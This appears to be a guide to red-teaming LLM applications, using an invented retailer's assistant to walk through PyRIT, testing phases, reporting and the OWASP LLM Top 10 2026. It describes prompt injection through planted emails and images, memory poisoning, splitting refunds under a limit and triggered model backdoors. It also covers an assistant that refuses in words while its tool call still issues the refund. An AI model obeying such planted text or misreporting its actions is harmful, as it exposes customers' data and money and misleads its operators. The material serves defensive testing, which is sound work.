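Testing by hand is slow, and a tester may overlook whole kinds of attack. Microsoft built a free toolkit called PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, to automate the repetitive work. PyRIT supplies sets of prompts and can transform them, for example by translation or encoding. It can also use one model to converse with the target and adapt to its replies. Other components score the outputs as likely successes or failures. A tester could write one planted email, have PyRIT produce several hundred variants overnight, and read the most promising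 results in the morning.

PyRIT has no built-in way to recognise that a refund was improper. Someone has to connect the toolkit to the retailer's email intake and write a check that reads the payment log. OWASP noted in 2025 that such tools typically specialise in standalone models or web interfaces, and that people still have to review the results because the quality of automatic scoring varies widely. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, assessed the toolkit through hands-on tests of agent threats, including poisoned memory and misused tools. It listed automated multi-turn conversations among PyRIT's strengths.

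Microsoft's team argues that people are also needed to judge outputs in specialised fields such as medicine, recognise harms that depend on language or culture, and consider how a distressed user might take a reply. These reviewers may read a great deal of disturbing material, so the team recommends looking after their mental health.

Models have improved greatly since the paper came out in January 2025, so automating some of this judgement may now be reasonable. But someone who knows about product safety should still set the criterion for cases such as the kettle advice. An automatic scorer can then apply that criterion to thousands of similar replies.

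### Persistence, escalation and impact

In the next phase, the testers take an attack that has worked and check whether its effects last or spread. For example, a planted email might cause the assistant to store a false note in its memory that a certain customer can get refunds without a receipt. The testers end the session, wait a day and start a new chat as that customer. If the note still influences the assistant's decision about a refund, the attack's effect has lasted beyond the original session.

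To test escalation, the team might try to get the assistant to exceed the £100 refund limit. The payment code may correctly reject a £270 refund that lacks a colleague's approval, yet accept three £90 refunds on the same order. The system would pass a test that tried only a single refund over the limit, even though the retailer would still lose £270 through the smaller refunds.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's criteria for suppliers make it a basic requirement to test how agents carry information between sessions. A typical mistake is to reset the assistant before every attempt. This makes the results easier to compare, but it erases the false note the testers planted before it can do any harm. The testers should instead wait until the end of the phase to delete what they planted, so that it doesn't distort later tests.

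In the impact phase, the team works out how much harm each successful attack could cause. For the false note, the team checks whether it affects one customer's refunds or everyone's, and how much money an attacker could obtain before somebody noticed. OWASP's 2025 guide suggests four levels of severity, though each organisation can define the levels for itself. "Critical" findings pose immediate safety or security risks, "high" findings have significant ethical or operational impacts and need a rapid response, "medium" findings need planned repairs, and "low" findings are minor issues to track.

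The findings that look worst in a screenshot are easy to rate as more severe than they are. An obscene poem from the assistant might alarm the directors more than a disclosed customer postcode, even though the disclosure could do the customer more harm. SpecterOps' *From Findings to Fixes* (2026), a guide from a company that sells red-team exercises, recommends prioritizing attacks whose impact the team has demonstrated, because time for repairs is limited and theoretical weaknesses are harder to rank.

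The Japan AI Safety Institute is more concerned about weaknesses that cause no direct harm, such as an assistant revealing how its internal systems work. It recommends correcting them because an attacker could use them to carry out further attacks. Both pieces of advice seem right, and they conflict only if the retailer treats low priority as a reason to ignore a problem. It can fix the address leak this week and the exposed system prompt next month.

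### Reporting and repair

The report has to show how often the attacks succeeded and how reliably the team identified the successes. NeuralTrust's summary includes the attack success rate and pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It also includes the scorer's recall (the share of real successes it catches) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless results it wrongly flags).

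Suppose the retailer's team sends 200 planted emails and an automatic scorer flags 30 as successes. People then review all 200 and find that 24 of the flagged cases are real successes, 6 are harmless, and the scorer missed another 8 successes. The scorer's success rate of 15 per cent (30 of 200) is close to the true rate of 16 per cent (32 of 200) because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But its recall is only 75 per cent (24 of 32), and its false-positive rate is about 4 per cent (6 of 168). Without the human review, the report would have left out a quarter of the successful attacks.

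A common mistake in reporting is to accept the scorer's verdicts without reviewing them. In some of the attacks the scorer missed, the assistant might have written a refusal while its tool call sent the refund anyway. A scorer that reads only the reply would count this as a failed attack.

In the Japan AI Safety Institute's process, the people affected review the report before it becomes final. This could prevent harmless output from being reported as a flaw. For example, an engineer from the order team might recognise that an apparently leaked address belonged to the retailer's own returns depot.

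The last phase is remediation. The red team usually leaves the repairs to the defenders, known as the blue team. NeuralTrust recommends that each confirmed attack also lead to a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule, and a regression test that runs automatically when the software changes. For example, the retailer's monitoring could raise an alert whenever the assistant requests a customer's record while handling a stranger's email.

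Limiting what the order lookup returns protects against both the planted email and reworded versions of it. Filtering out the email's exact wording is a typical mistake because it repairs only the example in the report. Another is closing the finding without repeating the attack. OWASP's 2025 guide includes retesting after repairs, followed by another report and debrief, and the Japanese guide also ends with a follow-up on the improvements.

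Microsoft's team expects this work never to be complete. It recommends repeated rounds of attacks and repairs, which the company used on its Phi-3 language models. The aim is to make attacks more expensive than they are worth. A repair can introduce new problems, so each round has to test the whole repaired system. For the retailer, this probably means a short exercise after each major change and a longer one at intervals, rather than one large exercise before launch.

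### A sample finding

OWASP recommends recording the test case, the evidence, the impact and the proposed repair for every finding. SpecterOps adds the root cause, meaning why the attack was possible. A finding for the support assistant might look like this invented example:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A stranger's email can make the assistant disclose another customer's address |
| System tested | A copy of the live assistant as of 12 November 2026, with its production prompt, tools and permissions, and invented customers |
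| Evidence | In 6 of 50 runs, the assistant looked up an order that did not belong to the sender and put the customer's address in its reply. Attachments: the planted email, the order-service logs and the captured replies for all 50 runs |
| Root cause | The order service gives the assistant an employee's access even when the context contains outside mail |
| Severity | Critical |
| Owner | The head of the order-service team, by name |
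| Immediate step | Turn off order lookup for incoming mail today |
| Fix | The order service returns no personal details to any run that contains outside mail. The reply asks the customer to log in |
| Repeat test | A direct check of the order service after every code change, and a set of planted emails after every change to the model, prompt or tools |

The severity is critical because the attacker needs only an email account and can keep trying. A reviewer might argue for "high" because each success exposes only one address. The retailer could accept that argument, but it should record the reason and decide whether the immediate step is still necessary. The governance programme covers who has the authority to keep order lookup switched off until the repair is ready.

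The head of the order-service team owns the finding because the missing check belongs in that service. If the people who write the system prompt owned it, they would probably add a sentence telling the assistant not to disclose addresses. This might reduce the number of successful attacks, but the assistant would still have access to every customer's record.

The direct check requests an address from the order service on behalf of a run that contains outside mail, and it passes only if the service refuses. This check doesn't involve the model, so its result should be the same each time. The planted emails test the whole assistant, and could include the original message and 20 variants, each sent ten times. The invented addresses appear nowhere else, so a program can search the captured replies for them. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project, helps teams turn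 known attacks on agents into automated tests like these. The retailer should also include some ordinary customer questions about deliveries, because an assistant that stopped answering email would pass all the other tests.

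## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The address leak in the sample finding falls under at least three entries on OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications. A stranger's email changed what the model did, which is prompt injection. The order service gave the assistant more access than it needed, which is excessive agency. The assistant then sent a customer's address to someone with no right to it, which is sensitive information disclosure. Entries throughout the list overlap like this because some describe how an attacker gets in and others describe the resulting harm.

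The current edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is the third since 2023. It is intended for developers, system architects and security teams. Each entry explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends defences.

### Risks 1 to 5

Prompt injection, meaning input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intent, has been first in every edition. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images or audio. For example, a customer's photograph of a broken kettle could contain faint text that leads the assistant to approve a late refund. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that sells security training, OWASP acknowledges that there is no reliable way to prevent injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the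 model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. If the retailer's payment code checks the delivery date itself, it will reject the late refund even if the assistant has approved it.

Sensitive information disclosure, in second place, happens when an application exposes confidential, regulated or proprietary data through a channel that shouldn't carry it. The channel may be the reply to a customer, but HackerDNA also lists logs, tool-call details and response times. Many of these leaks don't require a clever attack. Suppose the assistant looks for the returns policy on a shared drive where someone has also saved a spreadsheet of complaints. It might quote another customer's complaint in answer to an innocent question, even though the search worked as intended. Eric's (2026) guide to the OWASP document, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, gives least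 privilege for data sources as the main defence. The retailer would let the assistant search only the published policy on the drive.

Excessive agency, third on the list, means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The support assistant could have all three problems. Its order tool might be able to change delivery addresses as well as look them up, the tool's database account might be able to edit every customer's record, and the assistant might make changes without anyone's approval. An attacker could then use a planted email to make the assistant redirect a stranger's parcel to the attacker's address. OWASP advises removing tools the assistant doesn't need, then reducing the functions and permissions of the rest. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP's previous edition, gives the example of an assistant that only has to read mail but uses a plugin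 that can also send it. A hostile email could make this assistant search the inbox for private information and forward it to the attacker.

Supply chain risks are fourth, and they come from parts that someone else made. SC Media includes third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) as well as ordinary software packages. If the retailer installs a free connector so that the assistant can send email, the connector's author may be able to read that email. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a real case in which an unofficial package called postmark-mcp intercepted mail from about 300 organisations by adding a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. In a newer variant, which OWASP calls slopsquatting, attackers register the names of nonexistent packages that coding assistants recommend, then wait for programmers to install them. The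 main defence is to verify where each component came from and whether anyone has altered it.

The fifth risk, data and model poisoning, occurs when someone corrupts the data or the model itself, so the harmful behaviour is present before anyone types a message. The retailer can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it controls the documents its assistant searches. An intruder with access to the returns policy could change "thirty days" to "ninety", and the assistant would quote the wrong deadline to every customer who asked. A poisoned model can also behave normally until a particular phrase appears, so ordinary tests may miss it. HackerDNA warns that no patch will repair such a model, and that its owner has to recheck the data and then retrain or replace the model. OWASP mostly recommends data governance, such as controlling who can change the documents, along with monitoring for anomalies.

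### Risks 6 to 10

Unbounded consumption, the sixth risk, occurs when an application lets people use its model without adequate limits. An attacker may want to take the service down, copy the model by collecting its answers, or run up the bill. The 2026 entry emphasises how little the attacker may have to spend. Suppose the retailer accepts 20 emails an hour from each sender. If each email lists 100 order numbers and the assistant runs the model separately for each number, a sender can cause 2,000 runs an hour without exceeding the limit. OWASP therefore recommends capping spending and limiting tokens as well as requests. It also recommends circuit breakers, which automatically cut off an agent whose activity becomes abnormal.

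Misinformation, ranked seventh, is output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported but believable enough for a person or program to act on. It doesn't require an attacker. For example, the assistant might tell the warehouse that a parcel never arrived, although the courier recorded a delivery, and the warehouse would send a second kettle. OWASP advises basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying a claim before acting on it. The warehouse software could check the courier's record before sending another kettle.

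The eighth risk, hidden context exposure, occurs when users see text that developers intended only for the model. This text includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and internal policies. A customer who extracts the assistant's instructions might learn that refunds up to £100 need no approval, and then submit several claims for £90. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the context. Developers should therefore keep passwords and keys out of it and never rely on secrecy alone to control access.

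The ninth risk is vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the way many applications search documents. The software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. DCOD explains that an attacker can reconstruct the original text from these numbers, so a stolen index of customer complaints amounts to a leak of the complaints. Shared indexes are also a risk, because the software often searches the whole index before checking who may see what. If the retailer shared an index with other shops, one of them might infer something about the retailer's documents from the number of results or the response time. The main defence is a database that enforces detailed permissions during the search.

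Improper output handling, which comes last, means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. For example, an employee might review the assistant's draft replies in a web browser. If a draft contains a link to an image, the browser may fetch the image automatically, and the link can carry a customer's details to whoever runs the image server. The defences come from conventional web security. Programmers encode the output so that the browser treats it as plain text, and use parameterised queries when the output goes to a database.

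OWASP also arranges the ten risks in a diagram of three rings. The outer ring contains the entry points, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, which are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. The centre contains the resulting harms, which are disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation. Eric suggests first deciding which of these harms the organisation can least tolerate, then working outwards to find the defences that would prevent it. This is probably a better way for the retailer to set priorities than starting at number one. The retailer would need to add improper refunds to the centre, though, since they don't fit any of the three harms there.

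### How OWASP ranks the risks

In earlier editions, practitioners' judgement alone determined the order of the list. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the records, and that 6,639 of them (about 86 per cent) contained enough detail to classify. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

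The practitioners' vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking, and the incidents count for one quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads chose this split because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

The invented scores below show how incident data can affect a risk's combined score when it has a quarter of the weight. Each risk has two scores out of 100, one from the voters and one based on the incident record. The combined score is three quarters of the voters' score plus one quarter of the incident score.

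| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined score | Rank by vote | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 100 | 55 | 4 | 3 |

D's incident record lifts it above C. A stays first despite having the lowest incident score, because the incident record can add at most 25 points to any risk. That is enough to make up for a gap of about 33 points in the vote, but D is 50 points behind A there.

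The result depends heavily on the weights. If votes and incidents counted equally, D would come first with 70 points, and A would tie for last with 50. D would overtake A once incidents counted for more than about 36 per cent. On the real list, prompt injection is much like A and misinformation is much like D. OWASP's choice to weight votes three times as heavily as incident data therefore has a large effect on the order, so it matters why the votes and data disagree about these two risks.

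### Why prompt injection has so few incidents

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incident records alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach a public database. Citadelo, a security company, repeats this explanation but also says that exploitation of prompt injection in production is increasingly rare, which a retailer could take as a reason to spend its money elsewhere.

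OWASP's explanation is plausible, but incident counts could hardly disprove it. A high count would have shown that injection was dangerous, and OWASP takes the low count as evidence that defences are working. The explanation also leaves unclear why defences would keep down injection incidents but not data leaks. Companies spend a great deal on protecting confidential data too, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks about as high in the incident record as in the vote.

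Wilson's other remarks make the explanation harder to accept. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences could still explain the low count if most of the protection comes from outside the model, such as from limits on tools. But then the count would mostly reflect how many companies have put such limits in place, and would be weak evidence of whether attackers can fool the model.

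Counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones would help settle the question. If strong defences explain the low count, companies' logs should contain many blocked attacks for every one that succeeds. If few attackers try injection, the logs should contain few attacks of any kind. Logs only include the attacks that somebody recognised, so researchers could also set up decoy assistants with weak defences and invented customers, then see how often strangers attack them and what they try to steal.

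Another approach is to compare similar companies with strong and weak defences. If OWASP's explanation is right, the poorly defended companies should suffer many more successful injections. If both groups suffer very few, the risk is probably smaller than the voters believe, at least for now.

A third possibility is that the injections are recorded under other names. If a planted email made the retailer's assistant disclose an address, whoever reported the incident might describe only the leak. A classifier could then file it under sensitive information disclosure, leaving out the prompt injection that started the attack. OWASP could check this by sampling its 6,639 classified incidents and tracing how each attacker got in. Some injections may also never enter a public database, because vulnerability databases mostly cover products with many users, not assistants that a company builds for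 itself, as the retailer did.

Red-team results alone can't resolve the disagreement, because they can show that an injection works against a particular application but not how many criminals are trying it. The retailer can limit what its order service returns without waiting for an answer. The limit takes little work and would also protect customers if the assistant disclosed an address by mistake.

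### Why misinformation has so many

Misinformation is seventh on the list, two places higher than in 2025. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. Models' answers now also trigger tool calls and go into software, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that many practitioners still think of misinformation as a user believing a false answer in a chat window. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report about it, and an engineer spends three hours investigating.

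*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by Mend.io, which sells software-security tools, offers a different explanation. It argues that security practitioners underestimate failures that involve no attacker because they are used to looking for attackers. This is persuasive, since security practitioners vote on the list. But Mend.io also says the incident record shows that these failures are the most expensive. A count of incidents can't establish that, because a thousand wrong answers about delivery times might cost the retailer less than one stolen customer database.

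Misinformation may also be less common, relative to other risks, than the incident record suggests. A customer who receives a false answer can often recognise it later and complain, and a journalist can write about it. When an assistant follows instructions planted in an email, the victim may notice nothing. This difference would raise the count for misinformation and lower it for prompt injection, which could explain part of both disagreements.

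Even if the true figure is lower, the retailer has reason to take misinformation more seriously than the voters did. A security team that defines red teaming as requiring an attacker won't test for misinformation unless someone makes it part of the team's job.

### What has changed since 2023

The table uses the 2026 names. Three entries had narrower names in 2023: poisoning covered only training data, unbounded consumption was called "model denial of service", and misinformation was called "overreliance".

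| Risk | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure | Not listed | 7 | 8 | Down 1, new name |
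| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not listed | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

The 2023 list also had separate entries for insecure plugins and model theft. Later editions have neither entry, although unbounded consumption now includes using a model's answers to copy it. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 and added newer attacks to them.

Unbounded consumption rose four places on the list and excessive agency rose three, so Invicti is wrong to call the rise of excessive agency the biggest climb. That rise may still be more significant, because both the voters and the incident record supported it. Help Net Security attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to practitioners' growing worry about costs.

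Improper output handling moved furthest of all, falling down the list even though the entry covers more than it did in 2025. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says it fell because the risks above it became more urgent, while HackerDNA says it fell because web developers already know how to fix it. Either way, the retailer shouldn't leave this risk until last. If encoding the assistant's draft replies takes a programmer one afternoon, it makes sense to do that before starting on a harder problem from the top of the list.

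The change from "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" reflects a wider scope. Besides the system prompt, the entry now covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the application adds to the context out of the user's sight. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a support chatbot whose prompt contains the internal code for its best customers. An attacker who extracts the code can pose as one of them. The harm comes mainly from the application accepting the code as proof of identity, not from the wording of the prompt. SecureFlag therefore rates the severity of an exposure anywhere from informational to critical, depending on what the context contains and whether the application relies on its secrecy.

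The reordering also makes old references ambiguous. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and means misinformation in the 2026 edition, so a red-team report should give the year with the code. Checking OWASP's website may not be enough, because Eric found that on 12 August the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was already available elsewhere on the site.

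### Limiting the damage

The project leads begin the 2026 edition with the advice "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They expect someone to fool the model, and recommend building the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers could largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

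The repair in the sample finding follows this principle. A better filter might halve an attack's success rate, but the attacker could compensate by sending twice as many emails. Extra emails wouldn't help against an order service that withholds personal details. In ReversingLabs' article, Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth makes the general point that the permissions around a model can be deterministic even though its behaviour is probabilistic.

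Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, summarises four measures that Wilson recommends. They would apply to the retailer as follows:

- **Read-only tools:** the assistant gets a tool that can look up an order and do nothing else, rather than a general connection to the database.
- **The user's own identity:** when a customer asks about an order, the lookup runs with that customer's permissions and not an employee's.
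- **A policy enforcement point:** separate software checks every request from the model before it reaches the payment system.
- **Human approval:** a colleague has to confirm anything that would be hard to reverse, such as a large refund.

The 2026 edition also cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, which holds that an agent is in danger if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA recommends removing at least one of these abilities. The support assistant has all three when it answers the overnight mail, and turning off order lookup for that job would remove much of its access to private data. But the test mainly covers data theft. An assistant with no access to private data and no way to send messages could still issue an improper refund if it could read a hostile email and call the refund function.

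Containment doesn't replace every other defence. Checking the origin of a software package, for example, is meant to keep a bad one out, so Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database-software company Liquibase, exaggerated when he told ReversingLabs that every mitigation on the list limits damage after an attack succeeds. Eric counted six entries whose main defences rely on least privilege, permission checks outside the model or careful handling of its output. The supply chain and poisoning entries depend more on verifying sources, and the consumption entry depends on budgets. Filters are still worth having, as Citadelo points out, though they are now a lower priority.

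Misinformation is the hardest risk to contain because it can cause harm without special permissions or tool calls. If the assistant tells a customer that a kettle with a cracked base is safe, the customer could be hurt by believing it. The retailer could limit the assistant to approved safety advice or send such questions to an employee, but tighter database permissions would not help.

### Maccherone's objection

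Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high ranking of excessive agency. He argues in ReversingLabs' article that a system can only repair itself if its AI has enough agency to find and fix faults under general human direction. In his view, restricting the AI for safety would make the system less capable and also less secure, because the AI would be less able to close its own security gaps.

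Maccherone accepts the containment principle but expects companies to apply it badly, by adding ever more approval steps. Security teams can review conventional software before release because its behaviour stays largely fixed, but an agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it in advance. He would put the effort into feedback instead: detecting failures quickly, finding their exact cause, and letting the system adapt so they don't happen again.

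A retailer that sets a £100 limit on the refunds its assistant can issue may only discover by watching the assistant in use that several small refunds can get around the limit. Approval steps can also become useless if an employee has to confirm hundreds of refunds a day and stops reading them.

However, a limit doesn't require anyone to predict an agent's behaviour. The payment code can reject a refund regardless of why the model requested it, and the check works equally well on requests nobody had imagined. Pickerill argues that verification must happen outside the model for any agent with access to production systems. Mend.io similarly argues that a component cannot set the limits on its own damage. Mend.io sells verification tools, so it benefits from this view, but the reasoning is sound.

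An agent that repairs its own system is also exposed to the attacks it is trying to stop. To find out why the assistant disclosed an address, the agent would have to read the logs, which contain the attacker's email. If it also had permission to change the order service's rules, it might follow a hostile instruction in that email to weaken them.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because OWASP defines agency as excessive only when it goes beyond what the task needs. A repair agent needs access that a support assistant doesn't. The retailer could let a repair agent read the logs, write a fix and test it on a copy of the system, while an engineer decides whether the fix goes live. This would keep most of the benefit Maccherone wants. It would also slow repairs down, and the delay will be a bigger drawback as agents get better at making them. But as long as hostile text can influence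 the agent, faster repairs don't seem to justify letting it rewrite its own limits.

### What the list does not cover

A list of ten risks can't be exhaustive. The outdated video software that Microsoft's red team found was an ordinary software flaw, and the retailer could have a similar one even if it had addressed every risk specific to language models. The ranks also describe the field as a whole, so a particular shop may order the risks differently. Excessive agency is third on the list, but a shop may want to put it first if its assistant can issue refunds, and has little reason to rank it so high if the assistant can't call any tools.

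HackerDNA describes the list as an awareness document. It is not a certification and has no pass mark. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that security teams use the list to document AI risks for auditors and boards. This use can easily make it look more official than it is. The 2026 edition also has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two from NIST. The mapping helps a company find related requirements, but it doesn't show that the company meets them. If a supplier tells the retailer that its product is "OWASP Top 10 compliant", the retailer should ask what the supplier tested and what it found.

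The most important limit on the list's scope concerns agents. The project leads say the list covers a model as a component inside an application. When the model is an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, they refer readers to OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025. The boundary is blurry because excessive agency, which concerns what a model can do, ranks third on the list for components. Invicti reports that this entry and the one on unbounded consumption both cross-reference the agentic list. The retailer's assistant can issue refunds and remembers earlier chats, so it already counts as an actor and the retailer needs both lists.

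## Using the OWASP guidance to choose tests and defences

The retailer can use OWASP's lists to decide which weaknesses to look for, but it has to test its own assistant to find out which are present. In the sample finding, the entry on excessive agency could have led the testers to suspect the order lookup. The planted emails confirmed the weakness, and its root cause showed that the order service was the place to fix it.

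If the retailer only read the list, it would know that assistants can leak addresses but not whether its own does. Without a list, however, red teamers tend to find whatever their tools are good at finding. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* compares this to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the doors, but they could ruin an attempt to talk past the staff. If the bank was mainly worried about its staff, a good result on the doors would give it a false sense of security. A retailer that buys a tool for attacking its chat window could become falsely confident about its email in the same way.

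A successful attack doesn't always require a repair. In OWASP's procedure for prompt injection, a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and a quick alert and response can count in its favour. The retailer might accept an occasional improper £15 refund that it detects within the hour and can reverse, but it can't take back a disclosed address. The procedure also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in the test.

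### Lists, standards, test methods and runtime controls

Several of OWASP's other AI documents have similar names, but they serve different purposes. For the retailer with the £100 refund limit, a risk list can warn that an agent may misuse a refund tool. A standard sets requirements that an auditor can check, and a test method explains how to attack the limit. A runtime control blocks the second £90 refund on an order while the assistant is working.

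OWASP (2025) published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, an awareness list, on 9 December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the list's first entries. In agent goal hijack, hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do. In tool misuse, the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully. In identity and privilege abuse, the agent reuses, escalates or leaks access it has inherited.

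The planted email that obtains an address is a goal hijack on the agentic list and a prompt injection on the LLM list. The retailer doesn't need to choose between the labels. The agentic list is useful because it draws attention to what happens after the injection, such as whose credentials the assistant uses for the lookup.

Neither list defines what an application must do to pass. The *AI Security Verification Standard* (AISVS) comes closer, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters that OWASP intends to be testable. Each requirement has a level. Level 1 applies to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that deal with customers or personal data, and Level 3 to settings such as critical infrastructure. The support assistant belongs at Level 2 because it deals with customers.

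One requirement reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can check this by comparing the schedule with the records of when the assistant's passwords and keys changed. The check gives a yes-or-no answer, but a retailer that changed its keys every ten years would satisfy the wording, so someone still has to judge whether the schedule is sensible. OWASP also states that the standard is not a governance framework and doesn't define how to assess risk.

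One of the retailer's two main sources of test methods is the *AI Testing Guide*, which OWASP (2025) released in November 2025. It contains repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The guide's repository has separate application tests for direct injection, indirect injection and leaks of sensitive data. The guide also covers problems that can arise without an attacker, such as bias and a gradual decline in a model's performance. It draws on the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, so a team that reports under the 2026 edition has to convert the guide's codes.

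The other source is OWASP's *AI Exchange*, which had 383 pages in November 2026 and covers threats and defences as well as testing. It says it shaped the international security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. Its contributors keep changing it, so the retailer should record when it used each procedure. Otherwise, nobody may be able to tell a year later which version the team followed.

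OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is meant to help buyers distinguish serious adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security reports that good signs include attacks that another tester can reproduce and human checks of severe findings, while a promise of complete coverage is a bad sign. The criteria also tell buyers to reject scores that a supplier can't explain and to ask how long it will keep their data. For an agent, a more useful measure would be the rate of unsafe tool calls. The retailer could ask how many of the attacks its supplier counts as successful led to a call to the refund tool, and how many produced only rude replies.

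The *Agent Control Standard* defines hooks for controlling agents at runtime. A hook is a point where the agent's platform pauses so that other software can inspect the next action. Hooks fire when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory or runs code, among other steps. According to the project's launch announcement, the inspecting software can allow, deny or modify the action before it reaches live systems. The retailer's policy could add up earlier refunds on an order and deny the second one for £90. It could also modify an order lookup so that it returned no address.

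This standard is much less mature than its name suggests. Fogel (2026) reports in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that it was released publicly as version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026. It began at the security company Zenity, and OWASP announced on 2 September that it had received the project as a donation. In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, Montenegro (2026) found in June that major agent frameworks had not yet added native support. Microsoft had also released a competing Agent Control Specification, with the same acronym but incompatible details, six days after the launch. The retailer therefore can't assume its platform has the hooks, and may have to write its own check in front of the payment service.

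Montenegro also identifies a problem that better software won't solve. An employee who tells the assistant to deal with the overnight mail has authorised a goal, but may never have decided whether that includes refunds. A hook can enforce the £100 limit, but it can't check a refund against a decision that nobody recorded. For a narrow job, the retailer can avoid much of this problem by listing the job's actions in advance, but that becomes harder as the instructions become more open-ended.

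On 2 December 2026, OWASP's *Resources Library* still listed the December 2025 agentic list and version 1.0 of the vendor criteria. The table gives the version of each document that the retailer would cite.

| Document | Type | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Awareness list | The 2026 edition, published in December 2025 |
| AI Security Verification Standard | Verifiable standard | 1.0, with 1.01 in development |
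| AI Testing Guide | Test method | 1, still the latest on its project page in March 2026 |
| AI Exchange | Reference guide with test methods | No fixed editions, so cite the date of use |
| Vendor Evaluation Criteria | Buyer's checklist | 1.0 |
| Agent Control Standard | Specification for runtime controls | 0.1.0 at launch, part of OWASP since September 2026 |

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 other frameworks. If the retailer already follows one of them, it can use the mapping to avoid writing a second control for a risk that its security programme already covers.

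### Tests for the support assistant

The next table applies the 2026 LLM list to the support assistant. The last column assumes an outside tester with ordinary customer accounts and permission to send email, but no access to the retailer's internal systems or its suppliers.

| Risk | Test | Defence | Evidence kept | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Send planted emails and photographs many times each | Payment code checks the date and amount of every refund | All attempts, with contexts, tool calls and success rates | Yes |
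| Sensitive information disclosure | Search the documents with one customer's access and look for another's data | Limit the search to the published policy | Passages returned for each account | Partly |
| Excessive agency | Send improper refund and address-change requests straight to the services behind the assistant | Remove unneeded functions and cap total refunds per order | The permission list and the services' responses | Partly |
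| Supply chain | Compare every component with its approved source and version | Install only approved, verified components | A component inventory and the results of the checks | **Hardly** |
| Data and model poisoning | Alter a test copy of the returns policy, and repeat reference questions after each model update | Restrict who can edit documents and check where data came from | Edit history, data records and earlier answers | **Hardly** |
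| Unbounded consumption | Send one email that lists 100 order numbers | Cap model runs and spending per sender | The number of runs, the cost and the time of the cut-off | Yes |
| Misinformation | Ask ordinary questions with known answers, including one about a cracked kettle | Use approved safety advice and pass doubtful cases to staff | Answers, grades and the grading criterion | Yes |
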